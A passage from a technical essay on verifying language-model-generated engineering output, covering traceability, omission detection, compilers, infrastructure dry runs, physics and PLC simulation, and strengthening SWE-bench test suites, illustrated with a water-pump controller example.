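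Consistency is a weak guarantee, though. Hall and Eiers planted one fault at a time in the requirements, and all 64 faulty sets stayed consistent, even one where a rule requiring disconnection and an alarm below 33°C was changed to require the opposite. The sets stayed consistent because most safety rules have the form "if P, then Q", which holds whenever P is false. "If the level is at 20% or below, the pump runs" and "if the inlet pressure is low, the pump is off" pass a consistency check because a half-full tank at normal pressure satisfies both. The conflict appears only if someone asks the solver about a nearly empty tank with low pressure. Comparing each faulty rule with the original translation exposed 63 of the 64 faults, but a pipeline usually has no correct original to compare with.

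The translation can also lose an essential part of a rule. Hall and Eiers' formulas describe the machine at a single moment, so they only approximate a rule such as "stops and remains stopped". If the pump's trip rule were written in that form, a solver couldn't distinguish a pump that waits for a reset from one that restarts at 20%.

Other rules are hard to write as formulas. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looked for conflicts in prose rules about how an AI assistant should behave. A model simply asked to find inconsistent rules reported 16, none of them valid. A structured method extracted the rules, linked related ones in a graph, and had the model look for a concrete situation in which two rules applied and no behaviour could satisfy both. It reported 13 conflicts, 5 of them valid, at a cost of $56 instead of $5. Without the search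 for a concrete situation, the same method reported 221 conflicts, 3 of them valid.

### Why omissions are hard to see

Rules that check values don't catch missing ones, and language models used as reviewers have the same weakness. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that models were poor at noticing when text was missing from a document, but much better when a placeholder marked the gap.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested how well model judges detect missing facts in notes of medical consultations. They started from notes that they had checked against the transcript, then removed, added or altered one fact. Eight versions of a model judge scored each flawed note and its original. With ties counted as half, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50 to 63% when one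 had been removed. Guessing would give 50%. Telling the judge to look for omissions, or polling it eight times, helped very little.

Fox and colleagues argue that an omission leaves the judge no text to check. Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The better of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with an omission, along with 6% of the intact ones. The best of the ordinary scoring judges flagged 8% of the notes with an omission and 7% of the intact ones. Some of that gap is probably because the better method could use reasoning and the ordinary judges could not.

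### Tracing in both directions

Engineers had a practice of this kind, called traceability, long before language models. Someone splits the requirement into clauses and finds the part of the output that implements each one. For the pump, the list has four rows:

| Clause | In the specification | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| Start the pump at 20% | `start_level` | third condition |
| Stop it at 80% | `stop_level` | second condition |
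| Stop it at 90% | `trip_level` | first condition |
| Keep it stopped until an operator resets it | nothing | nothing |

The empty row exposes fault 4 before anyone runs the code, but only because the last two clauses have separate rows. If they shared a single row for "emergency stop at 90%", it would point to `trip_level` and look complete.

Tracing also works backwards, from each output value to the passage it came from. The three levels come from the requirement, and LT1 comes from the equipment list. The alarm and the five-second start delay have no source passage, so the pipeline should mark them as inferred. An inferred value may well be sensible, as a high-level alarm usually is, but the mark lets an engineer see that nobody asked for it.

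Models can leave out required items and add unsupported ones in the same task. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (2026) examined class diagrams, which show a system's data types and how they relate. In one case, the model left out a class that the text directly implied. In another, it added fields for date of birth and gender when the text only mentioned a patient record system.

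In *TraceDev*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built forward tracing into a system of cooperating agents. One agent links each step and condition of a requirement to a design element, and each design element to code, then reports missing links so that other agents can fill them. An older system without tracing had dropped the condition that the user must have logged in. On 58 requirements for a tourism system, removing the tracing agent cut the share of test scenarios that a model judged the code to implement from 54.8% to 39.9%. Part of that drop may come from losing the extra rounds of revision that the agent triggers.

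A link between a design and its code doesn't prove that the code implements the design. Chen and colleagues make these links by searching for a matching definition or call, so an empty function called `reset_trip` would count. *StructureClaw* (2026), which describes a system for structural engineering, similarly states that the system's execution records help to locate a missing model or analysis but don't prove that the engineering is correct.

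### Comparing a value with its source

A stronger check compares what the linked items mean. *Detecting semantic alignments between textual specifications and domain models* (Shimangaud, Burgueño and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check for domain models, which are diagrams of the concepts in a system. The software turns each element of the diagram into a plain sentence, such as "A car has a plate", and finds the sentences in the source text that seem to discuss the same element. GPT-4o then answers several differently worded questions about whether the generated sentence and a source sentence agree, whether they contradict each other, and whether one follows from the other. The software classifies the element by a vote over these answers, or leaves it unclassified if the evidence is too weak.

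On 30 correct diagrams, the method classified 339 of 443 elements and got two wrong. The researchers then planted errors, such as a wrong superclass or "one" in place of "many". The method found about 68% of them and raised no false alarms. It never approved a wrong element, so all the errors it missed were in the unclassified group, where about a quarter of the elements were wrong. A reviewer who read everything flagged or unclassified, a little over a third of the elements, would have seen every planted error. About a third of the planted errors would have gone undetected in a pipeline that treated "unclassified" as a pass.

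These figures cover small diagrams and only three kinds of planted error. Shimangaud and colleagues also exclude missing elements, because their method starts from what the diagram contains. It would confirm the pump's three levels but would not detect the missing reset.

### Taking fields away from the model

If a value can be traced to a single place in the source, the model may not need to write it. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned operators' shift logs into JSON summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections.

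The engineers listed every output field in a spreadsheet next to its source in the log. For over half of the fields, such as the timestamp, record number and severity level, the only correct value was already in the log. In the new design, software copies those values. The model only makes judgements, such as which section a record belongs in, and software uses the record number to attach each judgement to the original record. If the model returns a different severity, the software keeps the log's value and records the discrepancy.

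Joining by record number also checks references, since an invented number has no record to match. Missing records need a separate check. In the code that Microsoft published, the merge goes through the numbers that the model returned, so a record that the model did not assign would not appear. Comparing the output with the full list of numbers in the log would reveal the omission.

On 15 synthetic logs, the share of summaries with every required section filled rose from 0 to 47%, then to 73% and 100%. At 47%, all the remaining failures came from shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The engineers fixed these by having software write an entry listing what it had examined and recording that it had found nothing. But the 100% measures only whether sections have content, and the model's judgements can still be wrong. If the model overlooks a follow-up task in a handover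 note, the summary will now contain an entry wrongly recording that there were none.

Similarly, the pump's owner could enter the three levels in a form. Software would copy them into the file, and the model would write only the control function.

### When the clause list is incomplete

The forward trace is only as complete as its list of clauses, and a model asked to write that list may leave some out. In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) compared model-written lists with 71 requirements they had drawn up by hand from descriptions of three scenarios, mostly involving robots working with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview produced 55 requirements, which missed 28 of the 71. It often left out prerequisites, guarantees that a task finishes, and ways of detecting failure. It also added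 plausible requirements that the text didn't contain, such as a safe following distance. Another model call did the matching, and many matches were only partial, so the exact count depends on how strict the matching was.

The pump's reset is the kind of condition that went missing. If a model drops it from both the code and the clause list, the table has three rows, all filled, and the file passes. The gap would be easier to see if every clause had to quote the words it came from, because software could then highlight any part of the requirement that no clause quoted, such as "stay stopped until an operator resets it". A person could also approve the list, which is much shorter than the code and changes only when the requirement does.

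Neither remedy helps with fault 5, because even a perfect list has no row for failed sensors, and the code has no line to trace back. In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments*, Grynets, Fursov and colleagues (2026) describe similar gaps that testing missed. They asked GPT Codex 5.3 to write deployment files for three applications from the source code alone. All three ran and passed an end-to-end test, one after a version fix. None divided its network to keep services apart, and the two with an internal backend exposed it to the host machine. Source code shows which services connect to each other, but it usually doesn't show which must be kept apart.

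Grynets and colleagues sort facts by how far the available material determines them. Some are directly observable or derivable. Others are underdetermined, like a password that must match in two places but could have any value. The rest depend purely on intent. The researchers suggest recording the underdetermined and intent-only decisions in a short file alongside the code, but they haven't tested whether that fixes the omissions.

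For the pump, the sensor's name can be observed in the equipment list, but what to do when the sensor fails is a matter of intent. A field that allows "not stated" would record the gap, if someone thought to include it. A standing checklist could require that field for every sensor, and the pipeline could stop until someone fills it in. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industry report, similarly recommends looking for defects in the requirements text itself.

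### When to stop and ask

A pipeline can't ask about everything a requirement leaves open. *The Specification Spectrum* points out that programmers have always relied on unwritten assumptions, for instance about libraries whose code they never read. *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change the program's behaviour, and limits how many an agent may ask. By that standard, the pipeline should ask about the failed sensor, because the answer decides whether the tank can overflow, but not about what to call the pump's alarm.

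Comparing several translations of a requirement is one way to find such questions. Hall and Eiers had the model translate each dialysis requirement five times and used the solver to look for cases that the translations treated differently. The translations differed for 12 of the 64 requirements. For example, two of the rules covered flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400" mL/min, and the translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200, which is a specific question a person can answer. They had the model reword the requirements until all the translations agreed, before showing them to the user. Agreement then means the wording is clear, but the model may have chosen the wrong reading. And if the requirement omits a case, as with the failed sensor, all five translations will probably omit it too.

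Agents also don't reliably ask for missing information. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave them incomplete instructions for running and deploying software. They tended to ask when the target was missing, such as which of several branches to change, because that question has a short list of possible answers. When the aim was vague, they guessed or put the task off. How often they asked also depended on the agent framework. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under one framework and 10.5% under another, where it often stopped after a dry run without asking.

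A pipeline therefore needs a way for the model to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses a separate phase in which the agent may read files and question a simulated client but can't yet write the software. The agent's instructions require it to settle critical details, including the expected inputs and outputs.

Some gaps only appear in use. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has processed thousands of refunds below $100 and should consult someone before its first four-figure one. If nobody is available, the paper recommends limiting the agent to actions it can undo. Until the question about the failed sensor is answered, the pump pipeline could keep testing the control function in a simulator, but it shouldn't load the function into the controller.

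## Checking in the target environment: compilers, dry runs, simulation and deployment

All the checks so far work by reading the model's output, while the next ones test it on the tools and machines that will use it, or on close copies of them. These tests can find faults that depend on facts outside the file, such as which functions a controller has or which machine images a cloud provider still offers. They take anything from milliseconds of computing to days of an engineer's time, so it makes sense to run the quickest ones first.

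| Check | What it does | Faults it can find | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and type checker | Translates the program for its target | Unknown functions, mismatched types | Every name exists and the types agree |
| Static analyser | Searches the code for known bad patterns without running it | Common weaknesses, such as passwords in the code | None of its rules matched |
| Dry run | Lists the changes that a deployment would make | Invalid settings, broken references | The tool can work out a plan |
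| Simulation | Runs the program against a model of the plant | Wrong behaviour over time | The program behaved well in the chosen scenarios |
| Trial deployment | Runs the output on the real target, away from real users | Missing values, retired components, exhausted quotas | The target accepted the output that day |

### Compilers and type checkers

Fault 3 is the call to `start_delay_timer`, a function that the controller lacks. Python looks up a function only when it reaches the call, and the pump program reaches this one only when the level is at 20% or below and the pump is off. Above 20%, the program runs without an error.

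A compiler finds the fault without running the program. Many plants use a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors and valves. Engineers can program it in Structured Text, a compiled language. The compiler looks up every name in the program and in the controller's libraries, so it rejects the timer call wherever it appears. Type checking would also catch a comparison between the text "80%" and a number, if the schema hadn't already. In Python, separate tools check names and types.

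A successful compile shows only that the names exist and the types agree. Suppose the model replaces the missing timer with a real one that counts in milliseconds but leaves the delay set to 5. The program now compiles, but it waits 5 milliseconds instead of 5 seconds.

A pipeline should check generated code with the compiler that the target uses, because a different one may reject working programs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) prepared a working reference program for each of the 100 tasks in *PLCWorld*, a benchmark for model-written PLC programs. The open-source compiler MATIEC rejected 31 of them, 19 because of their notation for converting between types and 12 because they mixed numeric types in expressions. All 31 compiled once the researchers had rewritten those details.

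### Static analysis and unstated security requirements

Static analysers go beyond names and types to look for patterns that often indicate problems. Some flag neighbouring branches that do the same thing. The pump function has two such branches, which return `False` at the trip level and the stop level. This is a clue to fault 4, because a trip that does exactly what a normal stop does can't be holding the pump off. But most warnings about matching branches concern style, and few pipelines would block a release over one.

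Their main use in a gate is probably checking security, which people expect of software but don't write into the requirement. Insecure code compiles as easily as secure code. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reports that almost all the code from more than 100 models was syntactically correct, but it passed the security test only 56% of the time on average. In the latest round, which tested 11 new models on 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 did best at 68% and Qwen3.7-max did worst at 50%.

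The average combines very different results for different weaknesses. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report*, models passed 83% of tasks that tested for SQL injection, where an attacker's text runs as a database command, but only 15% of tasks that tested for cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script ends up in a page that other people load. SQL injection has a standard remedy that a model can copy from its training data. To prevent cross-site scripting, the programmer has to know which text came from outside and where the page will show it.

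Veracode sells scanning tools, so it benefits from alarming numbers. It also tested models on their own, on tasks where security mattered, without mentioning security in the prompt. The 44% failure rate therefore doesn't apply to model-written code in general, and a pipeline that states its security rules should do better. I still expect the ranking of weaknesses to be useful, since a team can use it to decide what to scan for first.

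### Dry runs

Cloud engineers describe servers, networks and databases in files called infrastructure code, and a tool builds what the files describe. Terraform, one of the main tools, has a `plan` command that does a dry run. It compares the files with what already exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete.

In *IaC Generation with LLMs*, Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write Terraform code for 458 tasks. They counted a script as technically valid if Terraform could initialise it and produce a plan, and 170 passed. The others produced 774 errors, of which 94.5% were violations of the cloud provider's schema. The most common error, with 326 instances, was a setting that the provider doesn't allow.

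The tasks came from an existing benchmark, IaC-Eval, which includes machine-checkable policies describing the intent of each task. Nekrasov and colleagues checked each valid script against a corrected version of those policies, and 46 of the 170 failed. In their taxonomy of intent errors, they counted 14 resources that didn't match the request, 12 missing resources, 10 outdated resources, and 6 cases with the right resources but the wrong settings. Terraform can't detect that a requested database is missing, because a file without one is still a valid description of a system.

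Giving the model relevant documentation made far more scripts valid, but about a quarter of the valid ones remained wrong:

| | Technically valid | Valid but wrong | Share of valid scripts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 170 | 46 | 27% |
| Text search of the documentation | 321 | 81 | 25% |
| Best method for validity | 385 | 100 | 26% |

The number of correct scripts rose from 124 to 285, but more than twice as many wrong scripts as before also passed the dry run, because more scripts were valid. The percentage of valid scripts that matched the intent stayed flat. This may understate how much documentation helps with intent, since the newly valid scripts could come from harder tasks. On the 134 tasks where the script was valid both with and without a text search, the search significantly improved the match with intent.

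GPT-4o is an old model. The original benchmark also had errors, which Nekrasov and colleagues corrected before running their experiments. Only 59% of its reference scripts produced a plan, and 117 of its 458 intent policies were wrong or too strict. A team that writes such policies for its own pipeline will probably need to debug them too.

A dry run is still useful for checking intent, because it lists every resource the code would create. Software can compare that list with the clauses of the requirement or with a budget. *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) describes a component that estimates the cost from fixed price lists and checks quotas and regional capacity.

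### Trial deployment in the cloud

Some errors appear only when the cloud provider tries to build the system. For example, a file may name a machine image that Amazon has withdrawn. The identifier has the right format, so a static check accepts it, but the provider can't start the machine.

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each stage adds. The researchers gave six models 153 tasks for CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure language. Each template went through a format check, then a schema check, then a live deployment in an otherwise empty account. CloudFormation treats everything in a template as one unit, so they could delete it all after each attempt. When a template failed a stage, the model received the error and tried again.

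| What they measured | Average result |
|---|---|
| Deploys on the first attempt | 24.6% of templates |
| Passes format and schema checks, then fails to deploy | 42.7% of templates that pass those checks |
| Contains every required resource | 58.8% of templates |
| Has every required setting | 40.5% of templates |
| Meets both intent conditions | 25.2% of templates |
| Meets a given security policy | 75.3% of policy checks |
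| Meets every applicable security policy | 8.4% of templates |

Claude 3.5 got every template through the format and schema checks within five attempts. The share of its templates that deployed rose from 30.2% after one attempt to 95.5% after fifteen. But only 25.5% of its final templates met both intent conditions, because the error messages covered deployment but not what the user wanted.

The two security figures are consistent, though they appear to conflict. If a template had to meet nine policies and had a 75.3% chance of meeting each one independently, it would meet all nine about 8% of the time. A gate that requires full compliance can therefore reject most templates even when the average pass rate is high.

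The intent results come from 51 sampled tasks, for which one expert listed the required resources and settings. A sound design that differed from the expert's list would count as wrong. The reference solutions were also longer than those for the usual Terraform tasks, averaging 155 lines compared with 42. That may be why three quarters of the templates missed the intent, compared with a quarter of the valid scripts in Nekrasov and colleagues' study. Neither figure is a general error rate for infrastructure code.

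Good output can also fail to deploy. While building their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues collected 465 public templates that passed the schema check, and only 200 of them deployed in the test account. Some of the others failed because they relied on a network or on other templates that the empty account didn't have. Similarly, the models' most common error was to leave a value such as a network name for the user to fill in. They apparently assumed that the network already existed, as it might in a real customer's account. A trial account therefore needs the same networks, permissions and quotas as the real one.

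Khan and colleagues use both a local emulator, which gives repeatable results, and temporary real accounts, which are more realistic. With GPT-5, their system scored 74.0 on the original version of the Terraform benchmark when it received deployment errors as feedback and 56.9 when it didn't, so deployment seems to provide information that the earlier checks don't. For a web service, a team can also test a change by releasing it to a few users first.

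### Physics simulations that run cleanly

Sometimes the model's output is the input to a simulation. Engineers use MOOSE, an open-source program, to calculate things like how heat spreads through a reactor. Its input file lists the terms of the equations to solve and the boundary and initial conditions. MOOSE will solve the equations in the file even if they are the wrong ones for the problem.

In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three models write input files for 220 problems and revise them using error messages from the simulator MOOSE. After revision, 74% to 83% of the files ran. But 39% to 40% of all the files ran and failed a comparison with the intended physics, so about half of the running files were wrong.

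Repairing an error can introduce this kind of fault. In one example, a simulation's term for change over time referred to an undefined material property. Deleting the term removes the error message, but the simulation then calculates a steady state instead of how the system changes.

Checking that a file starts to run is a weak test, so Song and colleagues also made 30 pairs of files, each with a correct version and a deliberately altered one. Every simulation converged, meaning the solver settled on an answer, and running the files exposed none of the errors.

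Their alternative rebuilds the equations from the input file and compares them with a list of terms that a model extracted from the request. Using the differences as feedback cut the share of files that ran but were wrong to 28–31%. The comparison can miss a wrong number in a correct equation, such as a bad value for conductivity. It also can't catch a misreading of the request that appears in both the file and the list.

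Physical sanity checks help, but wrong outputs can pass them too. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model had inverted the expression for gas density. A coating formed about 200 times too fast, yet the solver converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was nearly perfect. Those checks confirm that no material appears or vanishes, but catching this error requires a separate estimate of how fast the coating should grow.

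### Running a controller against a simulated plant

Control engineers have good reason to try a program on a simulated plant first. An error on the real plant could flood a pump room, which is harder to undo than a bad deployment to a cloud account that can be emptied and reused.

PLCWorld does this in a closed loop. The program reads the sensors and sets its outputs, the simulator moves the plant forward by a fraction of a second, and the plant's new state determines the next sensor readings. The loop matters because commands take time to act. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. The commands are in the right order, but if the gripper is slow, the lift rises without the workpiece.

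Kim and colleagues based their 100 tasks on control patterns from industrial projects. Half involve moving equipment into position, and the rest involve picking up, carrying or handing over material. Each program runs under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, for a total of 473 cases. The simulator checks separately whether the program finished the task and whether it broke a safety rule. The reference programs finished safely in every case, so every case can be completed safely.

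Six models wrote three programs per task, each in one attempt and without tools. A light initial check parsed each program and confirmed that it used the right inputs and outputs.

| Model | Finished the task, all cases | Passed the initial check | Passed the check, then failed or broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 98.2% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.2% | 82.5% | 30.7% |
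| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.4% | 72.4% | 33.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49.2% | 91.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 38.3% | 65.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-4o | 2.2% | 15.4% | 87.7% |

The last column is a share of the cases that passed the initial check, so it is that check's escape rate. GPT-5.5 has a higher escape rate than Gemini 3.8 Flash but finished slightly more tasks, because the check rejected far fewer of its programs. GPT-5.5 finished about 84% of the easy and medium cases, but only 24.5% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment. Even in the 758 cases it finished, Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a safety rule in 71.

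Compiler checks close little of this gap. Kim and colleagues also adapted four published workflows in which GPT-5.5 writes a program, checks it and revises it. In one, 208 of the 469 final programs that compiled still failed or broke a safety rule. In another, which used a different compiler, 179 of 452 did. None of the four workflows consistently beat a single attempt by GPT-5.5.

One of the failures had passed a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states for violations of stated properties. The task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver, which turns on a signal once it has the workpiece. The program waited for that signal before letting go. The properties, also written by a language model, contained the same misreading. The checker had no model of the plant, so it allowed the signal to turn on even when the receiver did not have the workpiece. In the simulation,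 the signal never turned on, and the gripper held the workpiece until time ran out.

The simulator is an approximation that doesn't model contact forces, and Kim and colleagues haven't compared its behaviour with measurements from real equipment. If a program fails in the simulator, that is strong evidence of a fault, because the tasks state how the equipment behaves, but a pass is weaker evidence that the program will work on a real machine.

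### Choosing the scenarios

The pump program now compiles, with the timer call removed. A simple closed-loop simulation for it might look like this:

```python
for step in range(steps):
    reading = sensor(level, step)
    running = control(reading, running, spec)
    level += inflow(running, step) - demand(step)
```

A scenario is a choice of `sensor`, `inflow` and `demand`. With a working sensor and ordinary demand, the pump starts when the level falls to 20% and stops when it reaches 80%. Water left in the pipe adds 3 points, so the level peaks at 83%. The simulation could run for a year of plant time without the level reaching 90%, so fault 4 would go undetected.

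| Scenario | What happens | Fault it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand | The level cycles between 20% and 83% | None |
| Someone leaves a second inlet valve open, then closes it | The level passes 90%, drains to 20%, and the pump restarts without a reset | 4 |
| The sensor fails at 50% and reads zero | The pump runs until the tank overflows | 5 |

The second scenario reveals fault 4 only if the simulator has a rule about the reset. If it checks only for overflow, the restart looks like the start of another normal cycle.

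The third scenario needs no such rule, because an overflowing tank is wrong for almost any plant. But the simulator has to keep the true level separate from the sensor reading, because it can't simulate a failed sensor if it passes `level` straight to `control`.

Even a well-designed scenario can miss a fault under the wrong conditions. To test their simulator, Kim and colleagues wrote 542 programs with deliberate faults. The simulator caught each one under at least one condition, but 16 of the 739 runs passed because the conditions didn't expose the fault. For the pump, the open valve has to let in enough water to reach 90%, and the run has to last until the tank drains.

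An engineer can draw up a first list of scenarios from the requirement by writing at least one that tests each clause. The clause "Keep it stopped until an operator resets it" leads to the open-valve scenario. No clause covers the failed sensor, so that scenario has to come from a list of ways equipment fails, such as a sensor reading zero, a reading freezing, a valve sticking, or the power going off and coming back.

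The simulator may also contain the same mistake as the program. If LT1 reports metres but the program and simulator both use percentages, all three scenarios run as though the units were right. A trial on the real controller, with the pump's power disconnected, would show a reading of 4.5 when the 5-metre tank is 90% full. In the same trial, engineers can unplug LT1 and see whether the controller tries to start the pump.

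## Running tests, and testing the tests

The open-valve scenario from the simulator also works as an ordinary test, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose the tests run the pump program by calling one function, `step(level)`, which takes a reading and returns whether the pump should run. A few lines of wrapper code around the model's function store whether the pump was already on.

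```python
def play(levels):
    pump = new_pump()
    for level in levels:
        running = pump.step(level)
    return running

def test_trip_stops_pump():
    assert play([10, 50, 92]) == False

def test_trip_holds():
    assert play([10, 50, 92, 60, 15]) == False
```

An `assert` line, or assertion, makes the test fail if its condition is false. The first test ends with the tank at 92%. The model's function has switched the pump off by then, so the test passes. The second test lets the tank drain to 15% without a reset. The function switches the pump back on, so the test fails and the pipeline catches fault 4.

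The first test would still pass if someone deleted the emergency stop, because the normal stop at 80% also switches the pump off at 92%.

### What a pass establishes

A passing test suite shows that the program behaved correctly on the inputs tried, in the respects the assertions check. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this holds only if the expected results are right and the test run is what it appears to be. The 67 checks in the incident described earlier failed the second condition because they executed empty strings for months.

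Even a sound suite can leave some code unrun, which a coverage tool finds by recording which lines or branches ran. A suite can also run code without properly checking the result. For example, a test could play the levels 10, 50, 92, 60 and 15, the sequence that exposes fault 4, and still pass because it asserts only that no call crashed.

Coverage can't find the second kind of fault. Four tests at 10%, 50%, 85% and 92% run every line of the model's function and all pass, so the tool reports 100% coverage. Coverage only checks whether existing lines run, and Fault 4 is a missing line, the one that should record the trip.

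### Using wrong patches to sharpen tests

Much of the evidence on weak test suites comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue and the code and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that came with the developers' fix, which serves as the reference patch. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers screened for fairness.

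Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used GPT-5 to strengthen these suites in two stages. The first stage looks for code that the tests don't run:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests, and writes more tests.
2. It reviews its tests for details that only the reference patch would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A program-slicing tool finds the lines that the patch could affect or depend on. It starts from the changed lines and follows the variables in both directions, to where they get their values and to where the program uses them, within the same function or class.
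4. A coverage tool lists which of those lines the tests still miss, and GPT-5 writes tests to reach them.

The second stage uses mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a program. Older tools make them with small mechanical edits, such as replacing `+` with `-`. Here GPT-5 instead writes up to two patches per task that look reasonable and pass the existing tests but are wrong. In one task, a file reader had to accept the word "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case. The mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the existing tests because they included only the first two. For each mutant that also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes.

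In a real example from the Django web framework, an issue asked for the PostgreSQL client to pass the database password through the environment variable `PGPASSWORD`. Environment variables must be text, so the reference patch converts the password with `str(passwd)`. The original test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches that left out the conversion passed. The test ran the faulty line, but only with an input that didn't expose the fault. The strengthened suite tries a number as the password, and those patches fail. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, so a strict reader could call the new test unfair.

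Yu and colleagues then collected 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard. The strengthened suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

| Tests added | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 of 500 | 10.3 points |
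| Plus tests for missed lines | 198 of 500 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests from mutants | 251 of 500 | 14.6 points |

Most of the gain came from asking a strong model for more tests while showing it the right answer. Writing tests for lines that earlier tests had missed added only 8 tasks, and using mutants added 53.

### Does it reject correct patches?

A stronger test suite is useful only if it still accepts correct alternative patches. SWE-ABS has two automatic safeguards for this, the loosening step in the first stage and a check that runs the tests on mutants that behave exactly like the reference patch. If such a mutant fails a test, the test is too strict, and GPT-5 relaxes it. Three model calls vote on whether each mutant is equivalent to the reference patch, and on a sample of 100, their verdicts agreed with human labels 98% of the time.

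Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the safeguards had missed new tests tied to the reference patch in 53 of them. In one task, the issue was that the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying binary data. The reference patch happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every fix to do the same. The researchers corrected or removed these tests before calculating the results above.

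They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. As Wu and colleagues point out, this is the share of tasks with a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the suite rejects, which remains unknown. Leaving out all 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2% of the patches, so the main finding does not depend on the hand-corrected tests.

Yu and colleagues also sorted 100 rejected patches by cause. In the March preprint, 47% had faulty logic and 35% were incomplete fixes. In the version presented at ICML, those figures were 46% and 29%, with more type and boundary errors. The categories are evidently a matter of judgement, but in both versions most of the rejected patches did the wrong thing or only part of what was needed.

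### How many passing patches are wrong?

Three other studies of SWE-bench Verified give different figures:

| Study | Passing patches examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 584, all on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 wrong (16%) |
| PatchDiff | 877 from three agents | About 11% wrong, by extrapolation |
| STING | About 3,850 from ten agents | 329 rejected (8.5%) |
| SWE-ABS | 11,041 from thirty agents | 2,184 rejected (19.8%) |

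In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests and looked for tasks where the reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results. Their 16% figure covers only the 26 tasks where they had already found a weakness, so it is weak evidence about passing patches in general. UTBoost's tests rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches from the later study, or about 1%. Boxi Yu led both projects, so this comparison does not come from a rival group.

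UTBoost also found faults in the software that reads the test results. When a log entry ran over two lines, the software could mistake a comment for the name of a test. Fixing this, without adding any tests, exposed 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified that the software had wrongly counted as passing.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran every test in each project, because the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers' fix changed. That alone caught 68 of the 877 patches (7.8%). They then used their tool, PatchDiff, to prompt a model for tests on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently, and found such a test for 260 patches (29.6%).

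A patch that behaves differently may still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. Adding the 23 patches that only the full developer suite had caught gives 97 out of 877, or 11%. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Much of the uncertainty is about what the issue required, which more testing can't settle.

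STING, from *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is the closest method to SWE-ABS and also writes tests to reject mutants. It found at least one surviving mutant in 77% of the tasks but produced usable new tests for only 211 tasks. Those tests lowered scores by 4.2 to 9.0 points. STING rejected 32 passing patches from the agent that SWE-ABS moved from first place to fifth, while SWE-ABS rejected 83.

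The gap probably has several causes. STING used a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, and filtered its tests more strictly. It rewrote the reference patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables or swapping the sides of a comparison, and discarded any test that then failed. A model also screened out tests that seemed tied to the reference. These filters removed 23% of the candidates. Li and colleagues inspected 66 of the rejected patches and judged them all invalid, though they describe one rejection as ambiguous. STING therefore seems to miss more wrong patches than SWE-ABS but reject fewer correct ones.

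### From the benchmark to a pipeline

SWE-bench's tests are weak for a reason that also applies to real pipelines. Developers write tests to confirm their own fix, and such tests are poor at distinguishing correct from incorrect attempts by other people. A team that uses an existing test suite to check model-written code has the same problem. The problem also occurs in other languages besides Python and on harder tasks. SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark in four languages, and lowered scores by 16.5 points on average.

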